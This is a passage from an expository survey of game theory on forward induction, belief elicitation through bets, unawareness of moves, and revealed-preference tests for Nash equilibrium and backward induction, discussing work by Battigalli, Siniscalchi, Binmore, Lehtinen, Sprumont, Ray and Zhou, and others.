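The bets also require him to know in advance what he would believe after a surprise. Battigalli, Catonini and Manili (2022), in *Belief change, Rationality, and Strategic Reasoning in Sequential Games*, point out that planning ahead doesn't require this. In their example, Isa is certain that Joe will quit, and she needs only that belief to choose her first move. If he continues, she can form a new belief and act on it, even if she couldn't have predicted what it would be.

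They proved that strong rationalizability makes the same predictions whether or not players can foresee their own beliefs in this way. Bob could therefore satisfy every requirement of forward induction and still be unable to bet sensibly on D at the start. A poor bet would show that he can't foresee his own beliefs, not that he reasons badly once Ann has entered.

Siniscalchi's theorem also assumes that players have the same beliefs about stated plans as about moves in the original game. This assumption can fail if the procedure changes what people expect, as the reduced strategy method may have done in experiments with centipede games.

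### Do bets bring back cardinal utility?

Siniscalchi specifies the rewards in units of utility, but experimenters normally pay money. Suppose Bob's utility is the square root of the amount he receives, and he can choose between a bet that pays 100 euros if Ann plans In-D and one that pays 50 euros if she plans to enter at all. If he thinks D is 60 per cent likely after entry, then once she enters, the first bet has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the second has a utility of about 7.1. He chooses the second, and an experimenter who ignored his risk aversion would wrongly conclude that he thinks D is less than 50 per cent likely after entry.

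The experimenter could correct for this by measuring Bob's attitude to risk, but that is the cardinal information an ordinal approach is meant to avoid. A better solution is to replace the 50 euros with a lottery ticket with a 50 per cent chance of winning 100 euros. Both options then lead to either 100 euros or nothing. If Bob prefers the prize to nothing and maximises expected utility, he will choose whichever option he thinks more likely to win.

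Paying the selected player only one of the three rewards, chosen at random, also helps. If the experimenter paid all three, Ann might hope for L but bet on R as insurance. When only one is paid, she must treat the bet and the game separately if she maximizes expected utility.

The experimenter can therefore measure beliefs without measuring anyone's utilities, but must assume that people evaluate lotteries by expected utility. Siniscalchi's axioms for structural preferences also use lotteries and a cardinal utility function. Börgers's dominance test can accommodate people with less orderly preferences. For example, someone who dislikes unknown odds, as in Ellsberg's urn, might prefer a lottery ticket with a 45 per cent chance of winning to a bet on D and also to a bet on T. No single probability of D would explain both choices, but the person's moves in the game might still pass the test.

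Bets are least useful for confirming certainty, which is the belief an ordinal observer most needs to establish. Entry followed by T shows that Ann likes z2 at least as much as z1 only if she was completely certain of L. If she chooses a bet on L over a ticket with a 99 per cent chance of winning, she could still have a 1 per cent doubt. If the alternative is the prize for certain, betting on L is rational only if she is certain of L, but even then she gains nothing by betting and might take the sure prize.

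If Ann cares what Bob receives, Siniscalchi's procedure may also lead her to rank the outcomes differently than she would in the original game. Bob gets a fixed payment when the experimenter selects Ann, so her moves no longer affect his share.

### Beliefs about beliefs

An experimenter can extend the procedure to what players believe about each other's beliefs. Siniscalchi suggests first eliciting Ann's beliefs about Bob's strategies, then letting Bob bet on what those beliefs are. The experimenter could continue to higher levels, although each level relies on the answers from the level below.

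Without such bets, moves can never disprove a belief about another person's thinking. Battigalli and De Vito (2021), in *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games*, make this point with a model that separates what people plan from what they do. If Ann unexpectedly enters, Bob may think that she planned to enter or that she planned to stay out and slipped, and her move is consistent with both.

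If players treat surprising moves as slips that won't recur, suitable assumptions about planning lead to backward induction. Treating those moves as deliberate leads to forward induction. An observer may be able to infer from Bob's later move which interpretation he used, but can't tell from Ann's entry which one is correct.

### The background to forward induction

Forward induction requires more than Bob's belief that Ann is rational. *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2002) works out the full list of assumptions, called rationality and common strong belief in rationality. Each player is rational and strongly believes that the others are rational. Each also strongly believes that the others are rational and strongly believe in everyone else's rationality, and so on.

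The claims have to build on one another because a surprising move can make separate claims incompatible. In Reny's centipede game, if Ann continues at the first turn, Bob can believe that she is rational or that she strongly believes he is rational, but not both, because a rational Ann would continue only if she hoped he would make a mistake at the end. Bob therefore gives up the longer claim, that she is rational and strongly believes he is rational, and keeps the shorter claim that she is rational.

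Battigalli and Siniscalchi proved that these assumptions lead to exactly the strongly rationalizable strategies if the players' shared background excludes no beliefs. This background consists of the conditional beliefs that players consider possible for themselves and each other, including beliefs about beliefs. Battigalli and Siniscalchi present the result as a way for users to judge whether the assumptions are plausible in a particular situation, not as a general endorsement of strong rationalizability.

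Real players often share customs or experiences that exclude some beliefs. Battigalli and Friedenberg (2012), in *Forward induction reasoning revisited*, imagine a society with a "lady's choice" convention, in which everyone assumes that the woman in a battle of the sexes will aim for her favourite outcome. The man, who has the outside option in their game, takes it because he expects this. With the roles swapped to match our example, everyone assumes that Bob will pick R, so Ann stays out.

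They also found which sets of strategies are possible across all backgrounds. A set of strategies for Ann and a set for Bob pass their test if we can find, for each strategy in Ann's set, a conditional belief system that meets three conditions, and can do the same for Bob:

- The strategy is sequentially rational given those beliefs.
- The beliefs strongly favour the opponent's set, giving it probability one whenever play is consistent with it.
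- Every other strategy that is sequentially rational given the same beliefs also belongs to the player's set.

The last condition is necessary because the opponent can't assume that a player with several best replies will choose a particular one. Any background consistent with common strong belief in rationality produces sets that pass the test, and every nonempty pair that passes comes from some background.

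In the outside-option game, three pairs of sets pass.

| Ann's strategies | Bob's strategies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| In-T | L | Ann enters, then they play T and L |
| Out | R | Ann stays out |
| Out | L and R | Ann stays out |

If the observer knows the rankings but not the background, entry followed by R is still evidence against forward induction, because no background leads to those choices. Staying out is no longer evidence against forward induction, because a convention that favours R would explain that choice.

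The background also affects what the observer can infer about an unknown ranking. Suppose everyone knows only that Ann ranks z1 above z4 and z5, and she stays out. If she was certain of L, 30 of the 40 possible rankings remain, and all of them put z1 above z2. If a convention made her certain of R instead, 30 also remain, but all of these put z1 above z3, and some put z2 at the top. The two groups share 24 rankings.

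### When players share a ranking but miss the best outcome

Battigalli's earlier theorem showed that forward and backward induction lead to the same path in games of perfect information without relevant ties. This result depends on a background that excludes no beliefs. Battigalli and Friedenberg show that, depending on which beliefs the background excludes, play can reach any outcome of a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium in which each player's strategy is sequentially rational for some beliefs.

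A game similar to one of theirs illustrates this. Both players rank the outcomes in the same order.

| How the game ends | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at turn 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob stops at turn 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ann stops at turn 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody stops | 3 | 3 |

Under backward induction, nobody stops. But suppose it is transparent that Ann is certain Bob will stop at turn 2. If she is rational, she stops at turn 1. If she continues, Bob can no longer believe both that she is rational and that she is certain he will stop at turn 2. He may then expect her to stop at turn 3, in which case his best reply is to stop at turn 2.

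Both players like the final outcome best, but a shared expectation keeps them from reaching it. An observer who assumed a complete background would see Ann stop and wrongly conclude that she didn't like that outcome best.

Other predictions hold for every background. In the standard centipede game, the first player stops at once. In a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times, both players always defect along the path of play. Therefore, if people in experiments have the assumed rankings and satisfy common strong belief in rationality, such conventions can't explain why they often continue in centipede games.

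### Why an extra assumption can add outcomes

In a game with simultaneous moves, an extra assumption about beliefs can only narrow the predictions of common belief in rationality, because someone who is certain of a claim is also certain of everything it implies. Strong belief differs because it also restricts what people believe after surprises, and a surprise can contradict a claim without contradicting a weaker one.

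A transparent belief that Ann is certain of R brings back the outcome in which she stays out, because of what Bob can still believe after she enters.

| Claim that Bob keeps as long as he can | Is it consistent with Ann's entry? | What Bob can expect after entry |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is rational | Yes, if she hopes for L | T |
| Ann is certain of R | Yes, if she isn't rational | T or D |
| Ann is rational and certain of R | No | T or D |

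Bob can strongly believe the combined claim but not each part separately. If he strongly believed each part, he would have to believe both after Ann enters, although together they imply that she stayed out.

### Unknown beliefs about rankings

Unknown beliefs are less of a problem for the observer if they concern only players' private characteristics, such as their preferences. Battigalli and Catonini proved in a March 2026 *Econometrica* paper that restricting what players initially believe about these characteristics never adds new paths of play and always leaves at least one path.

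For example, Ann's private characteristic might be her utility function, which also determines her ranking. An observer who doesn't know how likely Bob thought each possibility was can apply strong rationalizability without assuming anything about Bob's initial beliefs. The result will contain the true prediction whatever Bob believed. The theorem doesn't cover a convention that Bob will pick R, because that is a belief about behaviour.

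It also doesn't cover complete plans. In Battigalli and Catonini's signalling game, described earlier, restricting the receiver's initial beliefs leads to a reply to the unused message that the unrestricted procedure had ruled out. An observer of the path can ignore this difference, but it matters to an experimenter who collects plans. The strategy method reveals more of each plan, but the experimenter then needs to know more about the background to interpret it.

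The theorem also solved a problem in designing rules for allocating goods. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cora each have a private number, either 0 or 1. The value of a good to each of them is their own number plus two thirds of the sum of the others' numbers. A planner wants to give the good to a randomly chosen person whose number is 1, and to charge everyone with that number 90 per cent of the expected value of their chance of getting it.

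If the three report their numbers simultaneously and the planner doesn't know their initial beliefs, the planner can't reliably implement any rule that depends on the numbers, even approximately. But they can report in turn, with an extra message available to Bob if Ann reports 1. That message offers him a small chance of getting the good at a discount, which gives him a reason not to report 0 when his number is 1. Forward induction then leads everyone to report truthfully, and Bob never uses the extra message. By Battigalli and Catonini's theorem, this result doesn't depend on what the three initially believed about each other's numbers.

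### Moves the agent doesn't know about

The players discussed so far may have had mistaken beliefs about moves, but they knew which moves were possible. Schipper studies players who are unaware of some moves. The latest version of his paper, from April 2026, shows how being unaware of a move differs from being unable to make it.

In his example, Rowena acts first, then she and Colin choose simultaneously. Rowena can always choose B, S or M. In one version, her first action determines whether M is also available to Colin. If it isn't, he must choose B or S, but he knows that Rowena can still pick M. B is better for him than S if Rowena picks B or S, but not if she picks M. Neither of his moves can therefore be ruled out, and the observer can't predict which he will choose.

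In the other version, Rowena's first action determines whether Colin learns that M exists. If she doesn't tell him, he sees a smaller game in which both players have only B and S. B strictly dominates S in that game, so he picks B. Colin has the same two moves as before, but his ignorance of M lets Rowena predict his choice, so her best plan is to leave him unaware and choose M.

The observer therefore has to apply the dominance test to the game as the player sees it. Schipper's procedure tests the strategies in each smaller game first. If a strategy fails there, the observer also removes every strategy in the larger game that includes it, even those that would have passed the test there. Colin's S fails in the small game, so the observer removes every strategy that has him choose S while unaware of M.

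If Ann entered the outside-option game and played T without knowing about one of the moves, that would affect what we can infer about her preferences.

| What Ann was aware of | What her moves require | Rankings left out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Every move | z2 or z3 above z1, and z2 above z4 or z3 above z5 | 66 |
| Every move except D | z2 or z3 above z1 | 80 |
| Every move except Out | z2 above z4 or z3 above z5 | 90 |
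| Every move except Bob's R | z2 above z1 and z4 | 40 |

If Ann didn't know about D, an observer who assumed that she did would wrongly exclude 14 rankings. For example, she might rank the outcomes z4, z5, z2, z1, z3 from best to worst. D would have been better than T whatever Bob did, but she didn't know she could choose it.

Asking players for complete plans doesn't solve this problem. Schipper points out that a strategy in such a game is the modeller's description of what the player would do in each situation. It can't be a plan that the player makes in advance, because the player may not know about some of those situations. An experimenter who asked Colin what he would do if he learned about M would make him aware of M by asking.

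## Can preferences be read off choices in a game at all?

So far we have treated Ann's ranking and her beliefs as separate facts about her, and her moves as evidence about both. Some economists reject this and hold that a preference is just a pattern in someone's choices, so an observer who had seen enough choices would have nothing left to infer.

### Binmore's view of payoffs

The game theorist Ken Binmore has defended this position for games since the 1990s, with the Prisoner's Dilemma as his main example. In this game, Adam and Eve each choose Dove or Hawk at the same time. Each cell lists Adam's payoff first and Eve's second.

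| Adam's choice | Eve picks Dove | Eve picks Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Hawk | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Binmore derives Adam's payoffs from what Adam would do if he knew Eve's choice. If he would pick Hawk knowing that Eve had picked Dove, we write a larger number for him at the bottom left of the payoff table than at the top left. If he would also pick Hawk knowing that she had picked Hawk, we write a larger number at the bottom right than at the top right. Since the payoffs are derived from Adam's choices, Binmore thinks it is a fallacy to say that Adam picks Hawk because its payoff is higher.

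Adam would pick Hawk whatever he learned about Eve's choice, so Binmore concludes that a consistent Adam will also pick it when he has to guess what she will do. On this view, anyone who picks Dove must be playing a different game, and people who argue that rational players could cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma have misunderstood the payoffs.

The answers to the two questions show only that Adam ranks "I pick Hawk, she picks Dove" above mutual Dove, and mutual Hawk above "I pick Dove, she picks Hawk". Six of the 24 strict rankings of the four outcomes meet both conditions. One is the ranking in the table, and in the other five Adam prefers mutual Hawk to mutual Dove. The game is a dilemma only because both players prefer mutual Dove to mutual Hawk, and neither question asks about that preference.

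### What strategy choices leave out

Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argued that economists should abandon revealed preference. He thought its defenders had turned the reasonable demand that economics be testable into the mistaken demand that it never refer to subjective states. The mistake is clearest in games, because what a move reveals depends on what the player believes. Ann's choice to enter and then play T fits some rankings if she expects L and others if she expects R, so her moves can't be the same thing as her preference.

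Binmore avoids this problem by asking questions in which Adam knows what Eve has done. But Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, objects that if Adam knows Eve's move, he is no longer playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. He adds two reasons why choices in a game can't define the payoffs of that game. The observer sees only the moves the players make, so can't infer their preferences over the outcomes they avoid. And the players never get to choose between every pair of outcomes.

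Lehtinen illustrates the second point with a game in which Ann goes left or right, then Bob sees her move and picks one of two endings.

| Ann's move | Bob's first option | Bob's second option |
|---|---|---|
| Left | A: 2 for Ann, 4 for Bob | D: 0 for Ann, 3 for Bob |
| Right | B: 3 for Ann, 2 for Bob | C: 0 for Ann, 3 for Bob |

Ann likes B best, but Bob would choose C if she went right, so she goes left and the game ends in A. If her move defined her preferences, the observer would have to record that she likes A better than B. In a more extreme example that Hausman gave later, Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth, who then accepts or refuses. He would rather she accepted, but none of his choices could express that preference, because the decision is hers.

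In the outside-option game, z2 and z3 differ only in Bob's move. Ann can choose among z1, z2 and z4 if she is sure Bob will play L, and among z1, z3 and z5 if she is sure he will play R. She can therefore choose between the two outcomes in six of the ten possible pairs. Bob can do so in only two pairs, z2 and z3 or z4 and z5.

An experimenter can use transitivity to infer some preferences that choices don't show directly. Suppose Ann has Guarino's ranking (z2, then z1, then z5, with z3 and z4 tied last), and the experimenter tells her Bob's move in advance and offers her every choice she could face. Her answers show that she ranks z2 above z1, z1 above both z4 and z5, and z5 above z3. It follows that she ranks z2 above z3, but z4 could still be anywhere below z1. Even with a complete set of such answers, the experimenter could identify only 8 of the 120 possible rankings without ties.

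These gaps don't affect the dominance tests, which only compare outcomes against the same move by Bob. If two rankings differ only in the position of z4 relative to z3 and z5, as in this example, every comparison the tests use comes out the same under both, so the same strategies pass. The missing comparisons matter when the observer assigns probabilities to L and R, or wants to predict what Ann would do in a different game.

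### Choices the players would make

Binmore can reply that payoffs describe what players would choose if they were offered the outcomes outside the game. Lehtinen finds this reading acceptable, but he thinks Binmore loses both of the advantages he wanted by adopting it.

Adam no longer picks Hawk by definition, because a choice between two sure outcomes is different from the choice he faces in the game. We need a theory of play to infer one choice from the other, and in this game it is easy to supply. If Adam thinks Eve will pick Dove with probability p, Hawk is worth 2p + 2 to him and Dove 2p + 1, so Hawk is always better. Lehtinen finds this argument compelling, but it is a claim about rational players, and a real Adam could pick Dove and still be playing the same game.

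The appeal to observation also disappears. Nobody sees the choices people would have made, any more than they see preferences.

Binmore doesn't apply his argument to backward induction. He wrote in 1996 that in a finite game where players see all earlier moves, any behaviour fits backward induction if the theorist can "fill in the payoffs after the event". Lehtinen asks why the same complaint shouldn't apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

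Binmore reports that about half of inexperienced subjects cooperate when they play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. They may care about each other's payoffs, or they may be following a habit that suits repeated dealings, an explanation Binmore finds harder to criticise. Both explanations fit the choices equally well. Binmore also points out that behaviour changes markedly as subjects gain experience, so utilities fitted to their first attempts predict their later choices badly.

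Lehtinen draws a more general lesson from experiments of this kind. An experimenter can assume a theory of play and use it to measure preferences, or assume the preferences and test the theory, but can't do both with the same data.

### Pattern or state of mind?

Philosophers have debated the same issue outside game theory. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) distinguishes three meanings of "revealed preference theory": a research programme that builds tools for deriving utility functions from choices, the claim that economists should use only choices as evidence, and the claim that preferences in economics just are patterns of choice. The last is the most contested, and Beck argues against recent defences of it by Clarke, Vredenburgh and Thoma.

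Two objections have persuaded most philosophers of economics that preferring is not the same as choosing. The first is Hausman's point about belief. The second is that economists often explain people's choices by their preferences, and if preferring is choosing, this explanation only repeats that they made the choice.

The defenders reply that their view removes one step of inference, keeps economics separate from psychology, and lets a theory apply to any agent, whatever goes on inside it. Beck answers that the shorter inference is of little use if it can't produce explanations or predictions. Functionalists have the other two advantages as well. They treat a preference as a mental state but identify it by what it does, such as combining with beliefs to produce choices, so they don't need to know what it is made of.

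Thoma also argues that mental states are a poor match for the preferences in economic models. Someone might drink coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To fit both choices into one consistent ranking, the economist has to rank options as specific as "tea before an important meeting". Beck thinks this objection relies on mistaken assumptions about what a functionalist must say.

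*Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) defends the view that preferences and beliefs are real in the same way as electrons and other things scientists can't observe directly. It mainly criticizes a 2008 paper by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who argued for a "mindless economics" in which two theories that imply the same choices count as the same theory.

Dietrich and List say that this confuses the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists, for example, use broken pots as evidence for theories about how people lived. The available evidence can also change, as it did when physicists learned to detect particles that were once purely theoretical. Economists could likewise use what people say, or measurements of their bodies and brains, alongside what they choose. Dietrich and List also reject replacing beliefs and preferences with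 descriptions of brain processes, and accepting such evidence doesn't require it.

The disagreement affects Ann's ranking of z4 and z5. If a preference is a pattern in the choices she can make in this game, she has no preference between the two, because only Bob can choose between them. If a preference is a state of mind, she may have a strong one, and the observer could ask her. The second view better suits an observer who wants to know which ranking led to the moves.

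### Watching the same players in many games

Lehtinen's first argument assumes that the observer watches a single game. Someone who could change the game and watch again would see moves that were hidden before. *Modeling the Modeler* (2024) makes a related point about a subject who plays against a computer. If the computer goes left with probability α, watching the subject's actual moves provides the same information as an experiment that asks one question with probability α and another with probability 1 − α. If the experimenter repeats the game, both questions will eventually come up.

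*On the testable implications of collective choice theories* (Sprumont, 2000) applied this idea to games in which the players move simultaneously. The observer knows nothing about the players' preferences but can vary the moves available to them. A joint choice function records which joint moves the players select for every combination of available moves. The function is Nash-rationalizable if each player can be assigned a single ranking so that the selected joint moves are exactly the Nash equilibria in every case.

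Take the stage of the outside-option game after entry, where Ann picks T or D and Bob picks L or R. By removing moves, an experimenter can create five situations in which at least one of them has a choice. Sprumont's test has two parts, which Crescenzi (2025), in *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium*, puts in simple terms:

- Contraction: if the players select T and L when everything is available, they must still select T and L after the experimenter removes R.
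- Expansion: if they select T and L when only Ann has a choice, and also when only Bob has a choice, they must select T and L when both do.

Together, these conditions mean that the players select a pair of moves exactly when neither player would change their move if the other's stayed the same. Sprumont's contraction condition also has a second part. The two conditions above are not enough when ties are possible, because they permit someone to be indifferent between x and y and between y and z but pick x over z, which no transitive ranking allows.

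Suppose Ann and Bob play T and L in the full stage, but Ann switches to D when R is no longer available. This violates the contraction condition, so the observer rejects Nash equilibrium. Ann may still be rational. If she prefers z4 to z2 and z3 to z5, and expected Bob to play R the first time, both of her moves were best replies to her beliefs. The condition tests rational choice and correct expectations together, so a violation doesn't show which one failed.

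Choices that pass the test can still fit more than one set of preferences. Sprumont proved that when two players select a single pair of moves in every situation, any Nash-rationalizable record could also have come from players who cooperate, meaning that they always reach an outcome where no available alternative would make one better off without making the other worse off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, Adam and Eve each pick Hawk whenever it is available. They would do the same if they both ranked mutual Hawk first and mutual Dove last, in which case Hawk would be the cooperative choice. Their choices therefore don't reveal whether either of them prefers mutual Dove or mutual Hawk, whichever moves are available.

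Sprumont's test needs only rankings. *Nash rationalizability of collective choice over lotteries* (Demuynck and Lauwers, 2005) extended it to players who maximise expected utility and can randomise, but the observer must see the probabilities with which each player chooses.

### A test for backward induction

Ray and Zhou (2000), in *Game Theory via Revealed Preferences*, did the same for games in which players move one at a time and see all earlier moves. Their observer removes branches from a game tree and records the outcome in every smaller tree that results. They assume strict rankings and ask when subgame-perfect equilibrium could explain all the recorded outcomes. Such an equilibrium requires the players' strategies to be in equilibrium from every point in the tree onwards, and in these games it leads to the same outcome as backward induction.

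Their smallest example has three endings. Ann can stop, or she can continue and let Bob go left or right. The table shows three possible sets of results.

| Endings available | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right | Left | Left | Right |
| Stop and left | Stop | Left | Left |
| Stop and right | Right | Stop | Stop |
| All three | Stop | Stop | Left |

When only two endings are available, the player who moves where the paths to them divide reveals a preference for the one chosen. Ray and Zhou's first condition is that no player's revealed preferences form a cycle. The second is that if play passes through a point on the way to an ending, play that starts from that point must reach the same ending. Record 3 violates the second condition, because Bob goes left in the full game but right when he faces the same two options on his own.

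The third condition, subgame consistency, requires each player on the path to prefer the actual ending to the one that another move would have led to. Record 2 violates this condition. Ann stops in the full game, but Bob would go left if she continued, and she picks left over stopping when those are the only endings.

Record 1 meets all three conditions. Ann likes right best, then stopping, then left. Bob would go left, so she stops. If one person had made all these choices, the first condition would fail, because that person would have picked left over right, right over stopping, and stopping over left.

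Ray and Snyder (2003) added conditions that distinguish between play consistent with subgame-perfect equilibrium, play consistent only with Nash equilibrium, and play consistent with neither. The three records fall into these groups. In Record 2, Ann's decision to stop fits a Nash equilibrium because it would be a best reply if Bob planned to go right, although Bob wouldn't carry out that plan. In Record 3, Bob goes left when he would rather go right, which no equilibrium allows.

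Ray and Zhou proved that their three conditions are necessary and sufficient, so the observer can test backward induction without knowing anyone's preferences. This answers Binmore's worry about filling in payoffs afterwards. In the full game alone, each of the three endings fits backward induction for some rankings. But across all four situations, only 8 of the 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible records fit backward induction for any rankings.

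Ray and Zhou acknowledge that the test doesn't answer Lehtinen's second argument. If a player can't change one outcome into another by changing only their own actions, no record of play directly reveals that player's preference between them. Record 1 reveals that Ann prefers right to left, but only because she ranks stopping between them. If she preferred stopping to both, the observer would never find out which of the other two she liked better.

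The test also requires a lot of data. For the four-turn centipede game, which has five endings, the observer would need results from 26 different trees, and the players' rankings would have to stay the same throughout. With results from fewer trees, the conditions are still necessary, but Ray and Zhou don't know whether they are sufficient.

Schenone (2020), in *Revealed Preference Implications of Backward Induction and Subgame Perfection*, studied what happens when the person choosing has no consistent ranking. Suppose Ann picks the apple when offered an apple, a banana and a cherry, but picks the banana when offered only the apple and the banana. She also picks the banana over the cherry. Suppose she must now either take the apple or go on to a choice between the other two. Under backward induction, she compares the apple only with the banana she would pick later, so she goes on. But if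 she compares the apple with everything she could still get, she takes the apple.

Schenone proved that every subgame-perfect strategy is also a backward-induction strategy exactly when choices satisfy a contraction condition. Ann's choices violate this condition because she stops choosing the apple when the cherry is no longer available. Conversely, every backward-induction strategy is subgame-perfect only if choices satisfy a slightly stronger version of another standard condition, which concerns choices from larger sets. If Ann has a complete and transitive ranking, the two kinds of strategy coincide.

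### If the observer may choose the tree

Ray and Zhou's test works because the observer knows the tree. Bossert and Sprumont (2013), in *Every Choice Function is Backwards-Induction Rationalizable*, considered an observer who sees which outcome results from each set of available outcomes but knows neither the players nor the order of moves. They proved that any pattern of results could have come from backward induction in some tree.

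In one of their examples, five players can produce a pattern of group choices that looks impossible to explain by preferences. The group picks a over b, a over c, and b over c, but when all three are available it picks c, which loses to both of the others.

| Player | Ranking | What the player decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, c, b | Whether player 2 or player 3 moves next |
| 2 | b above a | Between a and b |
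| 3 | b, c, a | Whether player 4 or player 5 moves next |
| 4 | c above a | Between a and c |
| 5 | a above b | Between a and b |

When every option is available, player 2 would pick b, player 4 would pick c and player 5 would pick a. Player 3 prefers c to a, so would choose player 4. Player 1 can therefore get b through player 2 or c through player 3, and chooses c.

If b is unavailable, player 2 can only pick a. Player 3 would still bring about c, but player 1 prefers a and chooses player 2. If c is unavailable, player 4 can only pick a, so player 3 can bring about only a, which player 1 prefers to the b that player 2 would pick. If a is unavailable, players 2 and 5 can only pick b. Player 3 prefers b to c, so the result is b whatever player 1 chooses.

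This result depends on allowing the same outcome to appear at several ends of the game tree. Bossert and Sprumont point out that an earlier paper by Xu and Zhou (2007) allowed each outcome to appear only once, and that this restriction limits what backward induction can explain. With three outcomes, there are 24 possible patterns, and more of them can be explained when the observer knows less about the game.

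| What the observer assumes | Patterns explained out of 24 |
|---|---|
| One person with a strict ranking | 6 |
| Ann and Bob in the tree described earlier | 8 |
| Some tree in which each outcome appears once | 12 |
| Any tree | 24 |

*Every choice correspondence is backwards-induction rationalizable* (Rehbeck, 2014) later extended the result to groups that may select several outcomes at once and players who may be indifferent between outcomes. *Every random choice rule is backwards-induction rationalizable* (Li and Tang, 2017) extended it to choices and preferences that vary at random.

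An observer who sees only outcomes therefore learns nothing about preferences by assuming backward induction. This is a problem outside the laboratory, because someone who reads about a merger or a peace treaty knows how the negotiations ended but may not know who could have made which offer, or when.

### Why forward induction has no such test

According to Guarino, nobody had found conditions of this kind for forward induction as of 2023. One obstacle was that existing definitions used cardinal utilities, whereas these tests look for rankings. His own elimination procedure removes that obstacle, but he thinks a general account of how forward and backward induction differ across all dynamic games is unattainable.

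We can see part of the difficulty by giving Ann another move, M, after she enters in the outside-option game. The numbers represent only the rankings of the outcomes.

| Ann's strategy | Bob picks L | Bob picks R |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| In, then T | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| In, then D | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| In, then M | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

Without M, Guarino's procedure leaves only In-T and L. With M, it eliminates In-D and then stops. Ann could now rationally enter planning to play either T or M, so Bob can't tell which to expect, and Ann may reasonably stay out. Staying out therefore survives only when M is available. Sprumont's contraction condition forbids this, because Ann doesn't use M when she stays out. Under forward induction, though, an unused move can still affect what Bob can infer from the moves Ann does make.

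Versions of forward induction that start from an equilibrium have a different problem. Crescenzi proved that any theory that selects only some of the Nash equilibria must break one of two rules. The first is the expansion condition. The second requires the theory to accept every combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is best whatever the other players do. A test of such a theory would need different conditions from Sprumont's.

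Guarino expects progress in money-burning games and in games of perfect information without relevant ties, two classes where his procedure makes a single prediction. He suggests that some games with an outside option might follow. For the perfect-information games, Ray and Zhou's conditions already suffice. If the rankings are strict, Battigalli's theorem applies to every pruned tree, so a record that fits backward induction also fits forward induction.

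No test for the remaining games seems to have appeared since. The review of related work in a November 2026 version of Crescenzi's paper mentions the tests for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibrium but none for forward induction.
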